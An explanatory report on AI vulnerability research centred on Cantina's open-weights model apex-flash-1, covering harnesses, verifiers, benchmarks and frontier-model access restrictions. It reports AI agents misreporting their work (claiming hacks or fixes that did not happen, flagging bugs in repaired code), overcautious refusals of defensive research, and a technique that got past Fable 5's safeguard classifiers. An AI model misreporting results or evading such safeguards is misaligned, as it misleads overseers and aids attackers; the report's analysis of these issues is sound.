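# Cantina's apex-flash-1, an open-weights model for vulnerability research

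## What a model for vulnerability research does

On 4 October 2026 the security company Cantina, together with Yeta Labs, published apex-flash-1, a language model for finding and verifying vulnerabilities in software. Anyone can download and run it. Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026) reports that it solved 40 of 60 tasks in Cantina's own test, at an estimated cost of $2.38. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, solved 43 of the same tasks for about $74.68.

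A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend to allow. Vulnerability research means finding such flaws, showing that they are real and getting them fixed.

### One flaw, from the code to the repair

In an invented example, a company's staff claim their travel costs through a web app. They upload photographs of their receipts, and the app numbers each one. A page called "My receipts" lists only the employee's own. When someone clicks on a receipt, the browser sends its number to the server, which sends back the picture. The server checks that the person has logged in but not that the receipt is theirs, so an employee who sends the number of a colleague's receipt gets that receipt, which might show a hotel address or a medical bill.

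This is a very ordinary mistake, usually called "insecure direct object reference", or IDOR. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates it with invoices instead of receipts. IDOR is a type of broken access control, which still ranks first in the best-known list of web application risks, according to CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025*. apex-flash-1 trained mostly on similar flaws, with 72% of its training cases involving authorisation, identity or scope.

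A researcher starts by reading the code. Nothing in it looks broken, because the app runs without crashing and returns exactly what the user asked for. The code is flawed only because it breaks a rule, "employees see their own receipts", that perhaps nobody wrote down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known bugs of this kind. Its code review found 11 from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey.

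After reading the code, the researcher hypothesizes that the server does not compare the receipt's owner with the person asking. This may be wrong, since some other component could filter such requests before they reach this code. To find out, the researcher runs a copy of the app with two made-up employees, Ana and Ben, uploads a receipt as Ana and asks for it as Ben. If the server refuses, the researcher has missed a check somewhere and goes back to reading the code. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how the model Mythos Preview followed a similar process on the company's code. The model wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, ran it, read the failure and tried again with a different guess.

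A response without an error proves little, because the server may have sent Ben an empty page or one of his own receipts. So the researcher puts something Ben could not know, such as a random code word, on Ana's receipt and looks for it in what Ben received. The researcher has something to report only if the word is there. The report then states which account requested what, what the server returned, and what it should have returned.

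The proof matters to whoever reviews the report, because checking a submission takes far more human work than generating one, and AI has made generating them almost effortless. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% by 2025. Apple, facing its own flood of reports, capped how many a researcher may have open, which initially blocked a team that had found real flaws.

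The repair for the expense app is short. MITRE advises checking the user's permission at every access to the data. But a developer may add the check to the page that shows receipts and forget the one that exports them, or make it so strict that the accounts department can no longer open anything. *cve bench*, a test of AI-written repairs, records an example of the first mistake. An agent edited the right file, passed all the regression tests and declared the bug fixed, while another branch of the same logic still contained it. Repairs also lag far behind discoveries. Of 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported in open-source software, maintainers had patched 97 by 22 May, according to *cve bench*.

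### Finding, exploiting and proving

An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. Turning a description of a vulnerability into an exploit can take a great deal of work, but in the expense app it takes almost none, because anyone who sees the missing check already knows what to ask for.

Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, reports a test on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' scripts in the Chrome browser. Mythos triggered 39 of them, meaning it got the flawed code to misbehave. Google's Gemini and the open model Kimi triggered roughly half. A much harder part of the test required full control over what the program does next. Mythos achieved this on 30 of the 41 flaws, and Gemini and Kimi on none. (The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is unsettled, since Brumley's talk gives 68% but an article Brumley wrote in May gives only two flaws.)

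The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on a test of turning supplied flaws into working exploits. A larger system that combines it with GPT-5.4 scored 95.95% on a benchmark called CyberGym. In CyberGym, the agent receives the code and a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so neither test measures discovery. Some models are designed only for detection. *Antares-350M*, a small open model, searches a codebase and lists the files it judges to contain a reported vulnerability, but does not try to exploit it.

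Proving that a bug is real is a separate skill from finding one. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, most of them hedged with "possibly" or "in theory". In the expense app, this would be a model that confidently describes the missing check but never tries to open Ana's receipt.

### The model, its harness and the verifier

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To open a file or log in to the expense app, it needs an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. When the model outputs a request for the receipts code, the harness fetches the file and adds it to the model's input. The model then outputs commands to log in as Ben and request Ana's receipt, and the harness runs them on the test copy and returns the server's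 response. This continues until the model submits a result or the budget runs out. Every round uses tokens, so a long investigation with an expensive model can cost a substantial amount.

A good harness can matter more than a better model. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest swings in the company's tests came from adding a decent harness to a bare prompt. Part of the reason is that a model's context is limited. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session on a 100,000-line codebase usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it before the context fills up, so its harness gives the model many narrow questions instead. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a coordinating agent uses a running journal to decide what to investigate next. This method found previously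 unknown flaws with both commercial models and an open one. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says of agent tests in general.

The verifier is a separate program that checks whether the agent completed the task. It inspects the final state of the target and ignores the agent's own account. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked a flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. For the expense app, a verifier could look for Ana's code word in Ben's session. If the flaw let Ben approve his own expense claims, the verifier could check a claim's status in the database afterwards. Brumley prefers such checks to a second language model's opinion because models readily claim to have carried out hacks when they have not.

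A grader can also check a result when there is no damage to look for. In Anthropic's experiment with the 21 bugs, the grader ran each submitted input on both the flawed and repaired versions and counted a success if they behaved differently.

A verifier of this kind checks the result but not how the agent reached it. If Ana's test account had an easily guessed password, an agent could log in as Ana, collect the code word and pass without noticing the missing check. Tsarimi (2026) reports a similar case in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, in which an open model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a test by the security company Enclave. When the company went through the logs, it found that six of the break-ins had followed the planned path and five had taken another. Those five show that the model can get in, but they are not evidence that it can find the particular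 flaw the task was about.

### Training, publishing and testing

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users reach a hosted model only through a provider's service, usually paying per token. They have to send their code to the provider, which can refuse a request or close an account. The provider can also correct a fault for everyone at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of an open model cannot recall the weights or make anyone install an update.

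apex-flash-1 has 321 billion parameters, but it does not use all of them all the time. It is a mixture of experts: the network contains many parallel blocks, the "experts", and for each token a small routing component selects a few. The parameters that take part in computing a given token are the active parameters, 18 billion of them in the model that Cantina started from. The total determines how much memory the model needs (about 640 gigabytes at the precision of the published weights, so several large processors), while the active part largely determines how much computation each token takes. This is how a very big model can be fairly cheap to run.

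Cantina made apex-flash-1 by fine-tuning GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The method was reinforcement learning from checked outcomes. The model attempts a task, a verifier marks the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that the kinds of steps that led to a pass become more likely. Nobody has to write out a correct answer, but the model learns whatever the verifier rewards. Brumley gives the example of a program with several flaws in which any crash earns the same reward, so the model can keep going back to the easiest flaw and learn nothing about the rest.

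Cantina's tasks come in white-box versions, where the tester has the source code, and black-box versions, where the tester can only work from outside the running system. The flaw in the expense app is much easier to find with the source code, because the tester can see that the check is missing. From outside, a tester sees only that receipts have numbers and has to think of trying another one. Bengio and colleagues caution that results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see it, so a score that mixes the two needs to be broken down by version.

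The 60 test tasks come from 20 cases that Cantina held out of the training data, because a model could otherwise pass by remembering them. Anthropic checked its models for this by asking about the 21 bugs without showing any code. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that were public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven newer ones. The age of a case therefore matters too, since keeping it out of the fine-tuning data does not help if the base model was already trained on text about it.

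Cantina reports its result as pass@1, the share of tasks solved when the model gets one attempt at each. More attempts change the picture quickly. If a model has an even chance at some task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

and the chance that all three do is only 0.125. A cheap model makes extra attempts affordable, though they are worth little unless a verifier can pick out the one that worked.

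### The same work on both sides

A defender and an attacker do the same things until the defender reports the flaw. The company's tester and a nosy employee both notice the receipt numbers and try one that isn't theirs. The tester, however, uses a made-up Ana and then writes to the developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a tool for finding vulnerabilities quickly helps attackers, but also helps defenders who find and patch them first. The defender usually has the source code and a safe copy to experiment on, but the attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and many remain because repairs are slow.

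Models became able to do more of this work without a human during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By September, OpenAI had placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level of its own risk scale. Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that this level applies to a model that can independently find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) across many well-defended systems.

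Developers can train a model to refuse attack work, but a request to prove that a bug is exploitable looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Cloudflare repeatedly ran into refusals when it used Mythos Preview to examine its own code. The model refused to do vulnerability research on one project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but declined to write a demonstration that they were exploitable.

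## Cantina before October 2026

Cantina grew out of the blockchain business. Its chief executive, Harikrishnan Mulackal, previously worked on the programming language Solidity at the Ethereum Foundation, according to Devcon's *Harikrishnan Mulackal*. Programmers use Solidity to write smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money without anyone's approval. The Solidity compiler translates this code into instructions that the blockchain carries out, so the people who build it have to think hard about how what code does can differ from what it appears to do. His Cantina profile, *Hari*, also lists a background in pure mathematics and several reviews of blockchain code in 2022 and early 2023, including two for the marketplace OpenSea.

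Former Ethereum Foundation members who had built the compiler founded Spearbit in 2021, according to the firm's *Open Application*. Spearbit matched security researchers with teams that needed code reviews. Its co-founders included Mulackal and Alex Beregszaszi, a former co-lead of the Solidity team according to Cantina's *Alex Beregszaszi*. Cantina announced Beregszaszi's departure in December 2025.

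Spearbit had plenty of demand. A flaw in a smart contract can cost far more than the one in the expense app, because the code itself controls the money. Kaminer, who reported on Spearbit in 2023, mentions thefts of $625 million from the Ronin Network and $325 million from Wormhole in 2022. Spearbit had just raised $7 million, after $1.5 million in 2021, to build Cantina, a marketplace where freelance reviewers and small audit firms could sell their services. Cantina was to keep 20–30% of the fees.

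Cantina then added competitions, in which many researchers examine the same code for a share of a prize pool, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Cantina lists a $2 million competition for the Ethereum Foundation, and bounties of up to $15.5 million for the exchange protocol Uniswap and up to $5 million for Coinbase. Spearbit became the name of a select group of researchers whom clients could hire only through Cantina. In June 2026, Cantina's home page, *The Future of AppSec*, still showed almost only blockchain clients. The page gave totals of 9,020 researchers, 4,474 issues found and more than 200 projects.

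### From reviewers to agents

Cantina's first AI product had modest aims. The company's *AI vs. Attackers*, from early 2026, presents an "AI Code Analyzer" that continuously scans smart contracts and other code. In *The Year Threat Intelligence Got Smart, Why 2026 Web3 Security Requires AI*, Cantina promised a tool that would raise fewer false alarms and added that AI "does not replace expert review". Apex seems to be the same product under a new name, or its direct successor, since the Apex product page, *AI Security for Mission-Critical Applications*, still used the name Code Analyzer in February.

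By the summer the company was describing itself differently. On 30 July it announced $8 million in new funding led by Framework Ventures, which had also led the 2023 round. SiliconANGLE's *Cantina launches with $8M* (2026) gives the total raised as $16.5 million. That matches the new money plus Spearbit's two earlier rounds, so it covers five years and both firms. In its press release, Cantina (2026) called this a launch "from stealth", although it had already been running some of the best-known public contests in its field. It now wanted customers in healthcare, financial technology and other regulated industries, and it offered them an "autonomous security workforce".

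Cantina announced a second product, Clarion, at the same time. Cantina says Apex finds flaws, while Clarion's agents work out which ones matter, coordinate the repair and check that it worked. To do this, Clarion keeps a map of the customer's systems that includes who owns each one and what depends on it. Cantina still sells reviews of blockchain code, which it says human experts and AI carry out together.

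Cantina also told SiliconANGLE that it had "trusted access" at OpenAI and belonged to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gave it an early look at new models' security skills. Both arrangements depend on the provider's continued approval.

### What Apex does

Apex is Cantina's system, and apex-flash-1 is a model. Cantina has described running the same code through Apex with an older model and a newer one, so Apex does not depend on any particular model.

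Cantina's *Find what others miss* describes a process much like the one in the expense app. Apex starts from a code repository, a proposed change, a running application or a reported flaw. It investigates how an attacker could reach the flaw, then tries to prove that the attacker controls the relevant input and can do real damage. If the proof succeeds, Apex can write a fix, submit it for review and retest the application. Customers decide how much of this Apex may do without approval. They can order a quick, cheap scan, a longer audit with stricter validation, or a black-box test in which Apex uses a browser and logged-in accounts to look for flaws such as IDOR.

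Cantina's product page describes a case in which Apex tried 59 variations of an attack on an authorisation check, all without success. It then found an indirect route through an exposed monitoring tool and got the server to issue a valid login session for a different user. That persistence is impressive, but this is a single case chosen by the company. The retesting of repairs also deserves some caution, because repeating the original attack shows only that this attack no longer works. A repair can still leave the same bug in another branch of the code, as the agent's did in *cve bench*.

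### The Apex Field Report

Cantina's largest body of evidence covers Apex's first quarter of operation, from 8 April to 17 July 2026. Keshkamat's *Apex Field Report* counts 4,032 findings, about 40 a day, across 612 live web applications and APIs (interfaces that programs use to communicate), all of which Apex was authorised to test.

Each finding has a score on CVSS, a standard ten-point severity scale. Apex rated 124 findings critical and 578 high, together about 17% of the total. Most of the rest were rated medium. High or critical findings appeared in 37.4% of the targets. The median number of findings per target was four, and the maximum was 55.

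Secret and sensitive-data exposure, broken authentication and broken access control were the most common types, and together made up more than half of the findings the report classified. These are mostly failures to check something. Keshkamat points out that ordinary tests rarely catch them, because such tests confirm that the application works when people use it as intended. A test of the expense app would confirm that Ana can open her own receipt, but probably wouldn't check whether Ben can open it too.

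An attacker could exploit 53.0% of the findings without an account, and 93.4% without tricking a user into doing anything. The report also lists 99.9% as reachable over a network, but that figure is nearly meaningless for a study of web applications.

Six case studies, with names and technical details removed, show the upper end of the range. In two, Apex could run its own code on the server, in one without logging in. Two others involved stolen access tokens and the takeover of accounts without any action by their owners. In the remaining two, a leaked credential exposed personal data on a large scale, and a message field let an attacker run a script in other users' browsers.

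It is harder to tell how many of the 4,032 findings are real. Keshkamat's summary states that Apex formed hypotheses about possible attacks and looked for evidence of exploitable weaknesses, but leaves the method to the full report. It gives no false-positive rate and no count of findings that a person reproduced. The affected organisations' verdicts appear for only some of the case studies. The number is best read as a count of what Apex reported, because models readily report bugs that do not exist, as Cloudflare found. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads work on a competing AI tester called XBOW, credits its success to checking findings with conventional, deterministic programs and advises against trusting a language model's claim to have found a vulnerability.

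The study also cannot show how many flaws Apex missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in 612 live applications. Keshkamat's summary does not give the cost of the tests or the number of flaws the owners later repaired.

Keshkamat presents the results as a sign that companies now produce code faster than they can review it. That may well be true, but the study is weak evidence for it. Keshkamat acknowledges that the study does not record whether a person or a model wrote the vulnerable code. The study also covers a single quarter, with no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show that anything is getting worse.

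None of the findings came from apex-flash-1, whose base model appeared only in August.

### What outsiders can check

The evidence for Apex that is easiest to check is a much smaller set of 24 public disclosures in 15 software projects, which Cantina had listed by July. According to Cantina's *Topic permissions fail open during metadata errors*, the company publishes a disclosure only after reproducing the flaw, confirming its impact and coordinating the repair with the project. This standard is stricter than any in the summary of the field report.

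Four of the flaws were in RabbitMQ, a widely used program that passes messages between other programs. Cantina's *What four RabbitMQ advisories reveal about broker security boundaries* explains that in each one RabbitMQ made a decision using outdated or misunderstood information. In one, a program that was already receiving messages could keep receiving them after losing permission. In another, RabbitMQ treated a failed lookup of a user's permissions as if no restriction existed. OSV's public database entry *CVE-2026-57217* (2026) describes the failed-lookup flaw and rates its severity as high, at 7.0. Outsiders can therefore confirm that this vulnerability was real, but they must rely on Cantina's account of how much of the work Apex did without human help.

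Cantina also claims first place on HackerOne's US business leaderboard for 2026. Organisations run bug bounties through HackerOne, and a hunter's rank depends on whether they accept the hunter's reports, so a high rank is better evidence than a count that only the finder has checked. But HackerOne has many leaderboards, and Cantina doesn't always specify which one it means. On its product page, it claims to be "#1 on the HackerOne leaderboard", while in July it placed Apex "among the top hackers". FireCompass, a rival, reports that HackerOne resets the leaderboards every quarter and recalculates them daily. On 17 July, FireCompass itself was second for critical findings and first among newcomers on boards filtered to US businesses and web applications. Confirming Cantina's position therefore requires a dated copy of the exact board. XBOW's automated system had already topped the US leaderboard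 before Cantina, with 285 reported vulnerabilities.

The company's claim of $1 million in bounties is harder to test because many organisations keep their payments private.

### Cheap attacks and slow repairs

Mulackal explained the reasoning behind this in June, after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model. A post on Cantina's blog quotes Mulackal as saying that models increasingly carry out whole attacks on their own, and that the cost of an exploit is falling, in some cases to almost nothing. According to the post, withdrawing one model does little about this if others can do the same work, and the bypass of Fable's safeguards had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The post argues that defenders should concentrate on repairing their own software faster, since they cannot control what attackers have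 access to. Mulackal advises starting with old code that protects money or customer data, and testing continuously instead of once a year.

Decent evidence supports the part about repairs. SiliconANGLE cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in 19 editions. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. Cantina's own RabbitMQ work fits the pattern. Apex found the first flaws on 3 April, and the project published its advisories and fixes on 24 June, almost 12 weeks later. Cantina also cites the software company Kaseya, which attackers struck while repairs were under way for flaws that researchers had reported.

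The part about access is weaker, because models that find the same minor flaws may still be unable to do everything the best model can. In Brumley's test on Chrome's script engine, Mythos usually gained full control and the open model Kimi never did. Mulackal's claim about cost is much more convincing for missing permission checks, which are trivial to exploit once seen and are mostly what Apex finds.

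Cantina's argument is also in some tension with its product. If repair is the bottleneck, a machine that produces 40 findings a day could lengthen the queue of repairs. Cantina's answer is to sell the repair work too, which gives it a commercial interest in arguing that repair is the bottleneck.

Cantina has a more immediate reason to want a cheaper model. The company says that it uses trillions of tokens a month, though outsiders cannot verify this. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, even one trillion a month would cost $12 million a year, nearly three quarters of everything that Cantina and Spearbit had ever raised. Customers presumably pay for much of that.

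## April to September 2026: restricted frontier models and cheaper alternatives

Hosted models were expensive in 2026, and security companies could not count on access to the best ones. From April, these companies also had growing evidence that cheap open models could do part of the same work.

### Access to the strongest models

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and its security skills came from its strength in programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's announcement, it had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon to people who would use them less carefully, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

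Project Glasswing gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Everyone else had to wait for a version with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, which was released a week later. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate small AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like attack work. Anthropic set them to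 block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

Fable stayed online for three days. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

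Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, and added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and the open model Kimi K2.7. This account comes from a company defending its product.

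The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which makes Fable harder to use for a company that examines other companies' code.

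Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, call reliance on frontier models risky because a government may restrict a model or its developer may weaken it for security work. They are more concerned about hidden weakening than an outright block, because a company can plan around a model that refuses all security questions but may not notice that a model has become worse at them, or know why. An open model that a company runs itself does not change unless the company changes it.

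Two days after apex-flash-1 appeared, Anthropic expanded its programme for vetted security professionals to three tiers of access, with fewer blocks. Security companies could then use its best models more easily, but they still needed Anthropic's approval.

### What cheap models could find

Within two days of the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE had tested much smaller models on some of the bugs used to showcase Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an attacker complete control of a server. Fort explained where the function's input came from and asked eight models whether the code had any security problems. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

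The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on a very large number overflowing. Only one of eight models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem. Kimi K2 reconstructed most of it, while Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this capability "jagged" because the best model changes from task to task. Fort also argues that the system around the model, which is the kind of product AISLE sells, matters more than the model.

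The test gave the models the right function, so they didn't have to search for it, which is a large part of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader named Chase Brower found a more damaging problem by giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the flawed and repaired versions through the models, three times each for most of them. Every model flagged the flawed version every time, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the repaired version every time too. The value of a warning depends on how much more often it appears when the code really is flawed, and for these three models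 that ratio was

$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{repaired})}=\frac{3/3}{3/3}=1$$

so their warnings carried no information about whether the flaw was there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right all six times. Three runs on one function are not many, but this is enough to spoil the headline result of eight out of eight.

AISLE answered the first objection with an automatic pipeline that scans whole codebases instead of code chosen by hand. *System Over Model* reports that the pipeline repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. An outside researcher, clearbluejar, then ran the pipeline on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, as described in *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. It turned up in a second run, but among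 many false positives. Cheap models could therefore find the flaw, but separating real bugs from false positives was still a problem.

### Missing permission checks

The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws are errors in how low-level code handles memory and numbers. For missing permission checks like the one in the expense app, the most relevant evidence comes from Semgrep. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave a range of models the source code of real open-source applications with known IDORs, and the same prompt explaining what to look for. It scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

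$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that flags everything has perfect recall but terrible precision, and F1 punishes it for this.

GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had released that month, scored 39% and cost about $0.17 for each real flaw it found. The next best open model scored 23%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Semgrep's own product, which first lists the places where an application accepts requests and then points the model at them, scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5.

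The results suggest that an open model could compete with expensive ones at this task, at a price that makes it practical to scan everything. They do not establish that GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6, because its two-point lead comes from a single run on one dataset and the models ran in different harnesses. The harness listed for GPT-5.5 is marked in the results table as a colleague's assumption.

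Even that is less impressive given how many flaws all of the models missed. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep had each model scan the hardest application in its test five times. The application contains 27 known IDORs, and a typical scan found about four. Over its five scans, GLM-5.2 found six different flaws and Opus 4.8 only four, but Opus found nearly the same ones each time, while some of GLM-5.2's turned up in only one or two scans. Together, the models found eight of the 27, and Semgrep's product found just two of the other 19.

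About half of the missed flaws were hard to find because the permission check could have been in any of several places along the path of a request. The rest were no more complicated than the ones the models found. The models found a missing check in the application's code for downloading files, the textbook example of an IDOR, but missed the same mistake in its code for handling documents or prompts.

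Semgrep concludes that the models had learned the standard example but not the general idea. That is a fairly good reason to train a model on many different permission flaws, as Cantina later did, although Semgrep did not test whether such training helps.

### Fifteen bugs in Fider

Hacktron's test kept the harness fixed, unlike Semgrep's. Pedhapati and colleagues used Fider, a web application for suggesting and voting on product features. Its maintainers had recently repaired 15 flaws, all reported by XBOW and Aikido, two rival companies with AI testing systems. The repairs came after every model's stated training cutoff. Hacktron ran each of eight models in its own system, without internet access, and counted how many of the 15 flaws it rediscovered. Hacktron also ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in their developers' own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

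| Model | Harness | Flaws found (of 15) | Critical or high (of 7) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 7 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 6 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | Hacktron | 8 | 6 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Hacktron | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 4 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 (open) | Hacktron | 6 | 4 | 46% |
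| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 4 | 43% |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | Hacktron | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The weighted scores all fit a scheme in which a critical flaw counts five points, a high one three and a medium one one, for a total of 35. A single critical flaw therefore changes a model's score by 14 percentage points. DeepSeek's nine-point lead over GLM-5.2 equals one high-severity flaw.

Two open models in Hacktron's harness beat GPT-5.5 in Codex, so a cheaper model in a specialised harness can do better than an expensive one in a general harness. Hacktron's harness raised GPT-5.5 from 49% to 89%, but Opus 4.8 only from 43% to 46%. Pedhapati and colleagues guess that Opus's safeguards interfered, or that it found real flaws and then wrongly dismissed them. If the safeguards were the cause, the test is weak evidence of how well Opus can find flaws, but it does show how well Opus would have worked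 for a customer.

The open models still missed a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini found it.

The test also covered just one small application, and Hacktron sells the harness that performed so well on it. The answer key consisted of 15 flaws that AI systems had already found. Models got no credit for finding other flaws and no penalty for reporting false ones.

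### How far behind, and how much cheaper

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body and does not sell vulnerability scanners. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured the time lag between open and closed models. For each open model, the institute looked for the closed model with similar results and compared their release dates.

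The first part of the test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Each model got five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. During most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

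The second part used simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack from first access onwards. One simulates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then.

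AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked a security skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also have no defenders or alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, however, so they may be slightly better than their results suggest.

The open models were cheaper, but by very different amounts. On tasks that both models of a pair solved every time, AISI compared the cost per task:

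| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Closed cost ÷ open cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about 45 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about 2.5 |

So the better open model saved much less money. This was also true in the long attacks, where a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. The per-task comparison also excludes every task that either model sometimes failed, and a cheap model might need many attempts at those tasks.

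Although the lag is only four to seven months, the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On CAISI's own software engineering test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it above Opus 4.7 in coding. CAISI and the British institute later jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attack tasks and could not solve the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test, according to The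 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

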